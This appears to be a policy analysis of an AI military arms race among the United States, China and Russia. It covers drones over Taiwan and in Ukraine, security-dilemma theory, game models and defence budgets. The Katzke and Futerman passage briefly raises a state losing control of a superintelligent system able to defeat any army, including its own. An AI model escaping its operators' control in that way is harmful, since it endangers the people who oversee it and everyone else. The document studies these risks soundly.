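Chinese officials and military writers make similar arguments. In March 2026 China adopted a five-year plan that, according to the defence publisher Janes, gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* lists unmanned and intelligent warfare among the items new to such plans under Xi Jinping. Zhang Zhan, the political commissar of China's National University of Defense Technology, said in a party newspaper that one purpose of the plan was to develop new combat capabilities to "address complex security threats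 and secure national strategic advantages" (Jiang, 2026, *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*).

The Iran war strengthened the case in Beijing as well. The South China Morning Post reported on an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that took the war as proof of AI's military value. The article called a rapid shift to AI in combat "inevitable" and necessary for China to gain the advantage in future wars. But the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* describes warnings in Chinese military writing against judging modernisation by technology alone, when the army still has too few people who are both technically skilled and politically reliable.

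Beijing also says its aims are defensive. In a November 2025 white paper, it promised that China "will never seek hegemony or expansion" (Asia News Network, *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*, 2025). A government could sincerely have defensive aims and still want a military advantage, as Washington says it does.

Russia was not among the 26 governments that had endorsed a ban by 2019, and its president has tied leadership in AI to world power. If Russia really is losing soldiers faster than it can recruit them, it now has a more immediate motive as well, because weapons that need fewer soldiers are worth more to it than almost anything a treaty partner could offer.

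### Taiwan, seen from both sides of the strait

Taiwan offers perhaps the best case for building the weapons. China's forces vastly outnumber the island's, but an invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The defenders could make the landing fail without a matching fleet if they sank or delayed enough ships, and a drone costs very little compared with a ship full of troops. Amodei thinks drones would probably be key to the island's defence.

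American commanders have planned along these lines. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter China's advantage in numbers. The following year Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned "hellscape" to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. Autonomy would probably matter more there than it has in Ukraine, because Chinese jamming could cut drones off from their distant operators.

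Under this plan, Taiwan can use drones to offset China's ships and soldiers but not its drones, because China can build them too. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million this year. Longer-range drones also cost more, and a small quadcopter that works over a trench could not cross the strait. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, reports that the Pentagon wants both expensive, highly capable drones and vast numbers of disposable ones.

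China is already giving Taiwan reasons to arm. Early in 2026, according to Taiwan's defence ministry, a Chinese reconnaissance drone briefly entered the airspace of the Taiwan-held island of Pratas. The Chinese military called its flights in the area lawful routine training. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2026), which describes the incident, adds that drone warfare is now part of the Chinese army's annual training requirements.

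China's government counts on the threat of force to deter Taiwan from declaring independence. Drones that could reliably defeat an invasion would remove that threat, even if nobody ever launched them.

American drones based nearby would also worry Beijing because they might be used to strike the mainland. Ferguson proposes to equip US airbases and carrier groups with tens of thousands of drones for possible wars with Iran and China, and to build drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. He says such a force could have blanketed Iran's coast and struck its weapons depots, launch sites and nuclear facilities. A Chinese general would have to assume that it could do the same to China. Short-range Taiwanese drones that could hit ships in the strait, but not cities or missile bases on the mainland, would protect the island while threatening China much less.

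## The case that fear alone can drive the race

The security dilemma could draw the United States and China into an arms race even if neither wanted to attack the other. People who hold this view accept that China will probably build AI-enabled weapons, but they think it will do so largely out of fear, and that an American build-up would add to that fear.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of how fear alone can drive an arms race. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping. But a navy strong enough to do this could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. The British saw the threat from a German fleet much more clearly than the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

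A government that doesn't see that it threatens a rival will misread the rival's objections. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, agreed with a senator that no nation need fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union's complaints about the treaty could only mean that it was planning aggression.

Planners who expect the worst may not even consider restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways that Britain and Russia might build towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither country built.

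### Four possible worlds

Fear does not always lead to a race. Jervis argued that its effect depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the race dies down. It also matters whether existing weapons favour the side that strikes first, since that can turn a crisis into a war.

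The second is whether weapons for defence can be told apart from weapons for attack. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Together, the two variables give four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
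| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Most periods of history most resembled the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, when in fact trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. In Jervis's view, Europe could have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. False beliefs about a weapon can therefore start a race. No two great powers have yet fought each other with AI-enabled weapons, so beliefs about how these weapons would affect such a war remain untested.

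Whether drone swarms favour attack or defence probably depends on their range. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have meant ruinous losses for massed armoured attacks. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, take this as a sign that the weapons may favour defence, though they consider the question unsettled. Over a front line, then, both sides fly the same quadcopters, but the defender gains more from them.

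A swarm that can reach an airfield far behind the front works best by surprise, and Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise were almost always offensive. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb showed how exposed parked aircraft are. If both sides keep bombers, radars or missile launchers that a swarm could destroy on the ground, each has a reason to strike before it loses them.

Autonomous air defence looks like the best candidate for the doubly stable world, since a battery that shoots down drones over its own city can't seize another one. But whether it serves only defence depends on how an army uses it. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops. A battery fixed in place is therefore more reassuring to neighbours than one that can move with an army.

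Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate, so a country whose missile defences could stop the retaliation would be free to attack. If AI made missile defences that good, they could alarm a rival more than a new bomber would. Defences against small drones around a port or an airbase don't undermine deterrence in this way.

AI command systems are the hardest to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets and coordinates units can help plan an invasion or repel one, and satellite images can't show which it is for. Whether it favours attack depends largely on how much an army gains by acting a few minutes sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and might lead states to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. A commander who expects the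 enemy's software to act within minutes has little time to find out whether an alarm is false. If acting first also decides the battle, this is the doubly dangerous world, in which attack has the advantage and can't be distinguished from defence.

### What AI adds to the uncertainty

Meserole (2018), then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about how a rival will use AI from uncertainty about how powerful the AI will become. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanized artillery could do, but they didn't know how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. With AI, governments don't know the capabilities either. Short-term forecasts are feasible, but a better algorithm or a new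 kind of chip could make long-term forecasts wrong.

Because AI is so hard to count, two governments may each believe they are behind, and both will then try to catch up.

They may not even agree on what to count. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The writers treated a private company's success at a board game as evidence of American state power. Announcements that American companies make to attract customers could therefore add to fear in Beijing.

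The same confusion gives trade a use that Montesquieu and Angell did not discuss. Meserole argued that markets are a source of information about AI, because companies that trade learn what the other country can make. Cutting off trade would leave each government less sure of what the other can do. This is plausible for chips and commercial models, but sales figures are little help in judging how well an army has trained its targeting software. Trade also reveals less when companies keep their best models to themselves.

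### The game in numbers

A simple game shows when fear alone is enough to make a state race. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter. They give the value of each outcome to one state, and the rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, a state gets 5 rather than 4 if its rival restrains itself, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races, so it races however much it trusts the rival. Both states end up with 2, though each would get 4 if both restrained themselves.

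Now suppose that a state that races alone loses trade worth 2. Its payoff falls from 5 to 3, and restraint becomes the better reply to restraint. The game is now a stag hunt. If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint pays 4*q* on average and racing pays 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when

4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3.

If the lost trade is worth 3, racing alone is worth only 2 and the threshold falls to 1/2. Trade worth less than 1 would change nothing, because racing alone would still be the most attractive outcome. If enough trade is at stake, a state therefore needs only moderate trust in its rival, and trade does not have to increase that trust.

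This assumes the racing state is sure to lose the trade. If its partners have only an even chance of catching it, the expected loss falls from 2 to 1. Racing alone then yields 4, the same as mutual restraint, and a state with any doubt about its rival will race. Cutting off trade may also hurt the state that does it. If the restrained side loses 2 as well, and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

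Jervis put more weight on what happens to a state that restrains alone. He thought gains from trade were rarely enough to prevent war, but that a state which could survive being cheated could risk waiting to see what others did. The game supports his view. Suppose trade is worth 2 and better defences raise the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it did when the trade at stake grew from 2 to 3. Airfields that can survive a surprise drone attack might therefore encourage restraint as much as a large increase in trade.

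Repetition can encourage restraint even without trade. If the two sides choose again every year, and a state that races once faces a racing rival from then on, that state gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later one. Restraint is the better choice as long as the state values each year more than a third as much as the year before. This works only if the rival notices the cheating within the year and a one-year lead isn't enough to win a war.

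Making the race more frightening may not help. If a race between both sides led to a war that was worse for each than restraining alone, but racing alone still had a payoff of 5, the game would become what game theorists call Chicken. Each side would then try to convince the other that it would race no matter what, so that the other would back down.

### Richardson's equations

The game has two choices, but a state can build a little or a lot. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the build-up as a process in which each side keeps adjusting to the other. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, a symmetrical version of his model is

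d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *ax* − *my* + *g*

The left-hand side is how fast a country is adding arms. On the right, *a* measures how strongly it reacts to its rival's arms, *m* how heavily its own arms burden it, and *g* its grievance, the hostility that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The build-up stops when the right-hand sides are zero, which happens when each country's arms level is *g*/(*m* − *a*).

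If *m* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, both countries settle at an arms level of 4 when the grievance is 2, and at 2 when it falls to 1. So if trade makes two countries resent each other less, they end up with fewer weapons.

If each side reacts a little more strongly than its burden holds it back, with *a* = 1.1, the race no longer settles at any level. With time measured in years and both sides starting from zero, each reaches a level of about 34 after ten years if the grievance is 2, and about 17 if it is 1. In both cases growth approaches 10 per cent a year. In the long run, halving the grievance delays the race by about seven years but does not stop it.

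Trade could do more if it turned grievance into goodwill, making *g* negative. At *g* = −0.5, two equally armed countries would disarm if they started below 5 but would still race if they started above it. Trade would therefore have the best chance of working before the arsenals grew large. It might also change the burden of arming, *m*. A country that loses trade by arming has a higher *m*, which can stop a runaway race, but trade also makes countries richer, and a richer country can afford more weapons.

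Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable. If China, Russia and the United States each reacted to both of the others with *a* = 0.5, their reactions would exactly cancel the burden and their arms would grow without limit. China and Russia probably don't fear each other that much. If they reacted only to the United States while it reacted to both, then with a grievance of 2 the United States would settle at 8 and China and Russia at 6 each, compared with 4 each in a race between two countries. Arms would stop growing, but China and Russia would each face an American arsenal larger than their own and built partly in response to the other.

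Delay can destabilize even an arms race that would otherwise settle. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model countries as responding to past arms levels, since governments need time to gather intelligence, debate and build factories. For *m* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, their formula gives a limit of about 1.05 years, a third of what an earlier researcher had calculated. With a longer delay, the lead passes back and forth between the two sides in ever larger swings. Armies can update software well within this limit, but they often need longer to order and build a new fleet.

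These results depend on how good the model is, and Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He found support for them in the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, though he noted that other wars had begun without an arms race. According to Smith, later studies found only limited evidence of stable reactions of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting it at about the time they became nuclear powers. Some critics reject the idea of reaction altogether and think that states arm mainly because of pressures at home, such as arms industries. Those pressures can also make spending grow exponentially in both countries.

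The war in Ukraine shows how quickly armies can react to each other's drones, but Ukraine's reaction is poor evidence that fear alone can drive a race, because Russia began the war by invading. An updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how each side deployed drones in response to the other's. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI, hoping to make its drones more autonomous than Russia's.

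### Superintelligence and drones

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make perhaps the boldest claim for this view. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly everything, would be a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Babic and Wong say the same of AI in general, but Katzke and Futerman start from their opponents' assumptions. They argue that if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even that state has reason to fear the race.

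A racing state's rivals might attack before it finished. It might lose control of a system able to defeat any army, including its own. And the few people in charge of the system could overturn democracy at home. These risks make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, so a state would race only because it expected others to. The paper's illustrative payoffs, arranged as its text requires, are 10 if both restrain, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains is above 1/9. Even monitoring that missed a lot could provide that much trust.

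The result depends on each state's beliefs. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it will build. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security rather than expansion, but supporters of building doubt that this is true of China and Russia.

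The argument is much weaker for drones and other robotic weapons. A state that alone had a large fleet of autonomous drones would face some of the same dangers, including accidents and misuse against its own citizens. But it would not usually risk its survival, and it might win a war it would otherwise lose. For many governments, racing alone would then be better than mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals also have less reason to attack while the state builds its fleet, since they can build drones of their own.

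Some uses of AI come closer to the trust dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a state gains little by letting software launch its nuclear weapons if a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. The same may be true of command systems that would start a war faster than leaders could stop it. With drones that hunt tanks, the dilemma arises only if the state has something else to lose, such as trade. Katzke and Futerman themselves doubt that a treaty could cover AI in general, and they leave autonomous military drones to separate agreements.

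### How to reduce the fear

A reassuring statement is the easiest way to give a rival less to fear, but an aggressor would make the same one. Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that a government would suffer for breaking. An American president could publicly promise not to use powerful AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. They caution that the gain from breaking a promise may come to outweigh any damage to reputation, and that the next government may not want to keep it.

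They too write about AI that could shift the whole balance of power. The first difficulty is smaller for weapons that give only a modest advantage, but the second may be worse. A new government would need years to replace a fleet of ships, but it could let its drones attack without human approval by changing their software and orders.

Transparency can reduce some of the uncertainty. Meserole recommended public demonstrations of new tactics, war games to explore how a rival might use AI, and channels for Washington and Beijing to share information about technologies they had stopped selling each other. The Chinese navy held one such demonstration in 2018, when it tested a fleet of more than 50 drones in public. But a demonstration shows only the minimum a fleet can do, and it may frighten a rival as much as it informs them. Armies will also hide whatever an enemy could exploit.

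Hotlines let states talk after something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. If a faulty drone crossed a border or fired on a ship, a quick call could help the other side treat it as an accident. But the call helps only if someone answers before the other side's weapons fire back. States that want hotlines to work should probably also have a human decide whether to return fire.

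Limits on the weapons themselves are slower to reverse. A government could buy short-range drones rather than long-range ones, or fixed defences rather than mobile ones. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. Jervis considered the agreements one of the most ambitious attempts to help both sides defend themselves. They eased the problem for some years, until Japan renounced the naval treaty in 1934 and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

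His answer to the risk of cheating was to divide a large bargain into small steps, so that each side could check whether the other had kept its part before giving up more. Washington might, for example, hold back one type of long-range drone for a year and go further only if Beijing did something comparable. Inspections would help too, though neither side could be sure what the other would want in ten years.

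Reassurance can also fail because the rival really is an aggressor. The British of the 1930s, who had thought hard about how fear led to war in 1914, treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. Jervis, a leading theorist of the security dilemma, wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe". A cautious government would therefore begin with steps that leave it safe even if it has misjudged its rival. Sheltering aircraft from drones is one such step, because it protects them from an ambitious enemy and gives a frightened one no new reason to arm. Giving up long-range drones is riskier, since a country may need them to push back an invader.

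## Whether the United States, China and Russia are already racing

Politicians, generals and campaigners for a ban often speak as if an AI arms race had clearly begun. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first version of Directive 3000.09, thinks they are misusing the term, because he doesn't believe the great powers are arming in the way it implies. He still worries that fighting could become too fast for people to control, and he considers a total ban unrealistic.

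### Scharre's case against the term

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Countries may well race to adopt such a technology, and much can depend on who does so first. Europe's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, and that wealth strengthened its armies. Scharre expects the most important gains from AI to come in the same way, from its effect on the whole economy, and he sees a technology race in which weapons are a small part.

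Under a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979, an arms race requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it is above 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A country that modernises its army with a particular rival in mind is not racing, on this definition, unless its military spending also grows abnormally fast.

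Scharre accepts that the United States and China are the kind of rivals that could be in an arms race, but finds that their spending does not meet the test for one. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly on things other than weapons.

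He still held this view in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He put AI's share of the defence budget at about 1 per cent and said that it was "not even a priority", whatever officials claimed. Judging by what the Pentagon bought, he said, the real priority was the F-35 fighter. He called the contest with China an "adoption competition". The best Chinese AI might be 6 to 12 months behind the best American AI, but he thought the US military was at least five years behind both, and perhaps ten. A military that far behind gains little from its country's lead in developing AI, and more from working out how to use the AI it can already buy.

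### Why spending is a poor measure of cheap weapons

Wallace's thresholds apply to the growth of a country's whole military budget. Scharre's figures of 0.7 and 1 per cent are AI's share of that budget, and a small share can grow very quickly without raising the total much. If spending on AI rose from 1 to 4 per cent of the old budget in a single year and nothing else changed, the total would grow by only 3 per cent, which is normal by Wallace's test. An army could also pay for its drones by buying fewer tanks, without increasing its budget at all.

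Battleships cost so much that a race to build them was bound to show up in the national accounts, but a race to build drones might not. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, two million drones would take up only 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar budget, and the software that steers them costs almost nothing to copy once it is written.

Scharre recognizes that a competition can do harm even when little money is spent on it. One of his examples is poison gas in the First World War. Germany became interested in it partly because it feared what France was developing, and both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage. He also describes an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its fighting to keep up with the other. He borrows this wider sense of the term from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. His disagreement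 with people who say there is a race is therefore partly about how to define "arms race". For a government deciding whether to seek a ban, whether each side is arming because of the other matters more than whether anyone's budget growth has passed 10 per cent.

The spending test is still useful for checking casual claims of an arms race. SIPRI estimated that in 2024 military spending rose, after inflation, by 5.7 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Russia. Only Russia's spending grew as fast as in the arms races Wallace studied, and Russia was fighting a war.

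### What Washington has asked for and what it may get

American spending requests rose sharply in April 2026, when the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics", and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat jets, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For the year before, it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, about 240 times the earlier figure. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) notes that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.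 The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than that year's budget. Wallace's test requires two countries, and growth like this would easily qualify the United States as one of them.

Some of the jump is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, so the new total includes money that other offices used to spend. Much of it would also buy things other than drones, as the breakdown in Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, makes clear:

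| Part of the $53.6 billion request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying troops under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Unmanned systems and collaborative autonomy (presumably software that lets machines work together) come to $21.4 billion, about 60 per cent more than the previous year's $13.4 billion if the categories match. Funding for defences against drones more than quadruples. Collaborative autonomy, the part most clearly about AI, is 0.3 per cent of the $1.5 trillion. The Pentagon also pays for AI under other headings, but these figures don't show that Scharre's 1 per cent was badly wrong.

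Congress will probably provide far less. The administration hoped to raise $350 billion of its total through reconciliation, which lets a party with a narrow Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion of reconciliation money to expand the stockpile of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. It is unclear how far that overlaps with the April request. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has since said that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Rogers thought a smaller bill might cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran, which would pay for past fighting rather than a race with China. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending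 subcommittee, told Beinart (*Coons*, 2026) that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final budget would probably be closer to $1 trillion. That would be near or even below the current total, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same accounts.

*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate draft published in November, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. It lists $14 billion for the F-35. Other parts of the bill may also fund drones, but Scharre's remark about priorities still holds.

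The number of weapons may grow much faster than the budget. Hegseth said in October that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions in later years. If he gets hundreds of thousands this year, American forces will have changed a great deal even though Congress refused most of the money requested.

In September he also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command needs legislation from Congress. A command with its own officers tends to outlast the secretary who created it, and those officers will argue for more drones every year, whatever China does. Under Wallace's definition, spending driven by such domestic pressure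 doesn't count as racing.

### What prompted the American programmes

Replicator, Kathleen Hicks's 2023 programme of cheap autonomous systems, was a response to the size of China's forces. The Pentagon wanted the drones particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and DAWG later took over the programme. This looks like a true reaction to China, because it is hard to see why the Pentagon would have wanted those drones for the Pacific without China's fleet and its claim to Taiwan.

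The larger request of 2026 has more than one cause. In his 2025 memorandum, Hegseth complained that adversaries were making millions of drones a year. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, one of the officials presenting the budget, pointed to Ukraine and its ability to fight "at cost and scale" when DefenseScoop asked him about the need for drones. Hegseth also cited Ukraine when he announced the new command. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives both reasons: a threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", which it names as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and slowness in applying lessons from modern battlefields.

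If China had stopped building drones in 2022, the United States would almost certainly still have bought large numbers of small ones, because it had seen them stop armoured columns in Ukraine and had faced them in the Middle East. It would also still need defences against drones, because intruders have been flying them over its bases at home. But it would probably have bought fewer of the long-range systems suited to the Pacific, and bought them later.

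Directive 3000.09 is a better guide than the budget to whether fear of falling behind is changing what the weapons may do. It allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what is appropriate. Scharre told Rodriguez that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though many senior officers talk as though it does. The Pentagon could therefore field weapons that choose their own targets without breaking its rules. If it used the waiver for urgent military need more often, or used the update ordered in June 2026 to weaken the reviews, that would be a sign of racing.

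### China's programmes

China publishes much less about its spending, so outsiders rely on contracts, parades and official writing. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched tens of thousands of Chinese military purchasing records from the previous year and found 343 AI contracts. From these they estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate was rough because the records would not include secret purchases. Like Scharre's figure for the United States, the estimated spending was a small part of the country's military budget.

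At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China's army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, some apparently meant to fly with piloted fighters, as well as very large underwater drones, four-legged ground robots and lasers for shooting down drones. Reuters reported the following month that Norinco, the state arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself using AI from DeepSeek. A parade shows that a drone exists, but not how many the army has or whether the software would work against jamming.

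Chinese interest in these weapons began partly as a reaction to the United States. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studied Chinese military writing in 2017, found that early Chinese thinking about AI in war drew heavily on American plans. In 2019, a Chinese defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. AI has since become part of a long modernisation with its own targets, most recently those in the five-year plan adopted in March 2026. The plan's purpose is still to enable China to fight a strong opponent, obviously the United States, above all over Taiwan.

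There is little sign, though, that China adjusts its drone orders in response to those of the United States. Chinese planners would probably have wanted uncrewed aircraft and underwater drones even without Replicator, because these weapons would help them find and attack American ships. They would want fewer if American forces were not in the western Pacific. China is reacting more to the general military strength that the United States has had there for decades than to its latest drone programme.

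### Russia is in a different race

Russia wanted military robots before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its early results were poor. In Syria in 2018, its Uran-9, a small robot tank, repeatedly lost contact with its operators. Since 2022 Russia has been racing against Ukraine rather than China or the United States.

Jamming has been the main reason for adding autonomy to weapons in the war in Ukraine. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, carries a small Nvidia computer to recognise targets in the final phase of its flight, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable also avoid jamming, because they don't rely on a radio signal. Russia began to use them widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed. Each side has responded to what the other had just done, often within months, so this is an arms race by almost any definition that includes competition during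 a war.

Less autonomy has been documented than talk of killer robots suggests. Investigators who take apart a Lancet can identify its computer, but they can't tell from the chip how well the software recognises a tank or how often Russian crews rely on it. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, but it does not attack them. Scharre said in 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still under remote control and did not cooperate with each other. Kempkey and colleagues found in August 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm, though the parts were maturing quickly. The clearest Russian exception to remote control is the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence classes as autonomous, though that does not mean it operates in a swarm.

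American restraint would make little difference to Russia while the war in Ukraine lasts, because Russia would still have to counter Ukrainian drones. The United States matters to Russia because it supplies Ukraine with money, weapons and intelligence. If the fighting stopped, Russia would still have large drone factories and experienced crews. It might keep building against NATO or let much of the industry go, and its wartime production is poor evidence for either outcome.

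### Whether they are reacting to each other or learning from the same wars

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether the competition is "genuinely reciprocal or just parallel modernization". They treat wars such as the one in Ukraine as laboratories, where one army tests a weapon in combat, other armies see that it works, and their governments then shift money to similar weapons. American generals cite Ukraine, while the Chinese military's newspaper cited the Iran war, in which the United States fought.

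The United States may start by copying what works in Ukraine, but it also hurries because it sees its rivals learning from the same war. These two explanations are hard to separate because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons and technology. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran has sent its Shahed drones to Russia and passed what it learned from their use on to the Houthis in Yemen.

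Cheap drones could make the competition more reciprocal. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that AI may make quantity more cost-effective, which would benefit countries that can mass-produce drones. If leaders believe this, they will start to count each other's factories, and a country's safety will depend on how many drones its rival makes. Hegseth already reasons this way when he complains about millions of foreign drones. An army that only wanted to copy Ukraine's methods would buy enough drones for its own units and care much less about the foreign total.

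If the two countries are racing rather than modernising in parallel, one should slow down when the other does. Neither Washington nor Beijing has tested this by slowing down. The Senate's refusal of most of the drone money might serve as an accidental test, but only if Chinese planners were sure that the cut was real and would last, and Hegseth's promise of millions gives them reason to doubt it.

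On the evidence so far, the United States and China are racing only in a loose sense. Both want AI-enabled weapons partly because the other is strong, and the United States started some programmes in direct response to the size of China's forces. But there is no sign that they are matching each other as closely as Britain and Germany did, ship for ship, before 1914, and each would have bought much of what it is buying anyway. This weakens the argument for trade and a ban, because a promise of restraint from one side would remove only the part of the other's build-up that the first side caused. It also weakens the claim that America has no choice because the race is already on, since the two countries have more room to slow down than they would in a true spiral.

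### How talk of a race can help to start one

Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) called the idea of an AI race "both wrong and counterproductive". Machine learning, they argued, is a set of tools with uses as different as recognising faces and writing symphonies, so it is unclear what it would mean for a country to win at it. They compared the fear of Chinese AI to American fears of Japan's economy in the 1980s, and thought it mainly reflected American insecurity. They wanted the United States to keep its lead in military AI while talking to China and Russia about safety and nuclear command, and they feared that a government which saw only a race would refuse to share data even for disaster relief.

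They also expected AI to improve existing weapons only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That fairly describes the Lancet, in which AI guides the last stretch of the flight. It fits less well with the 2026 plans to build whole commands and budgets around autonomous systems, though these are still only plans.

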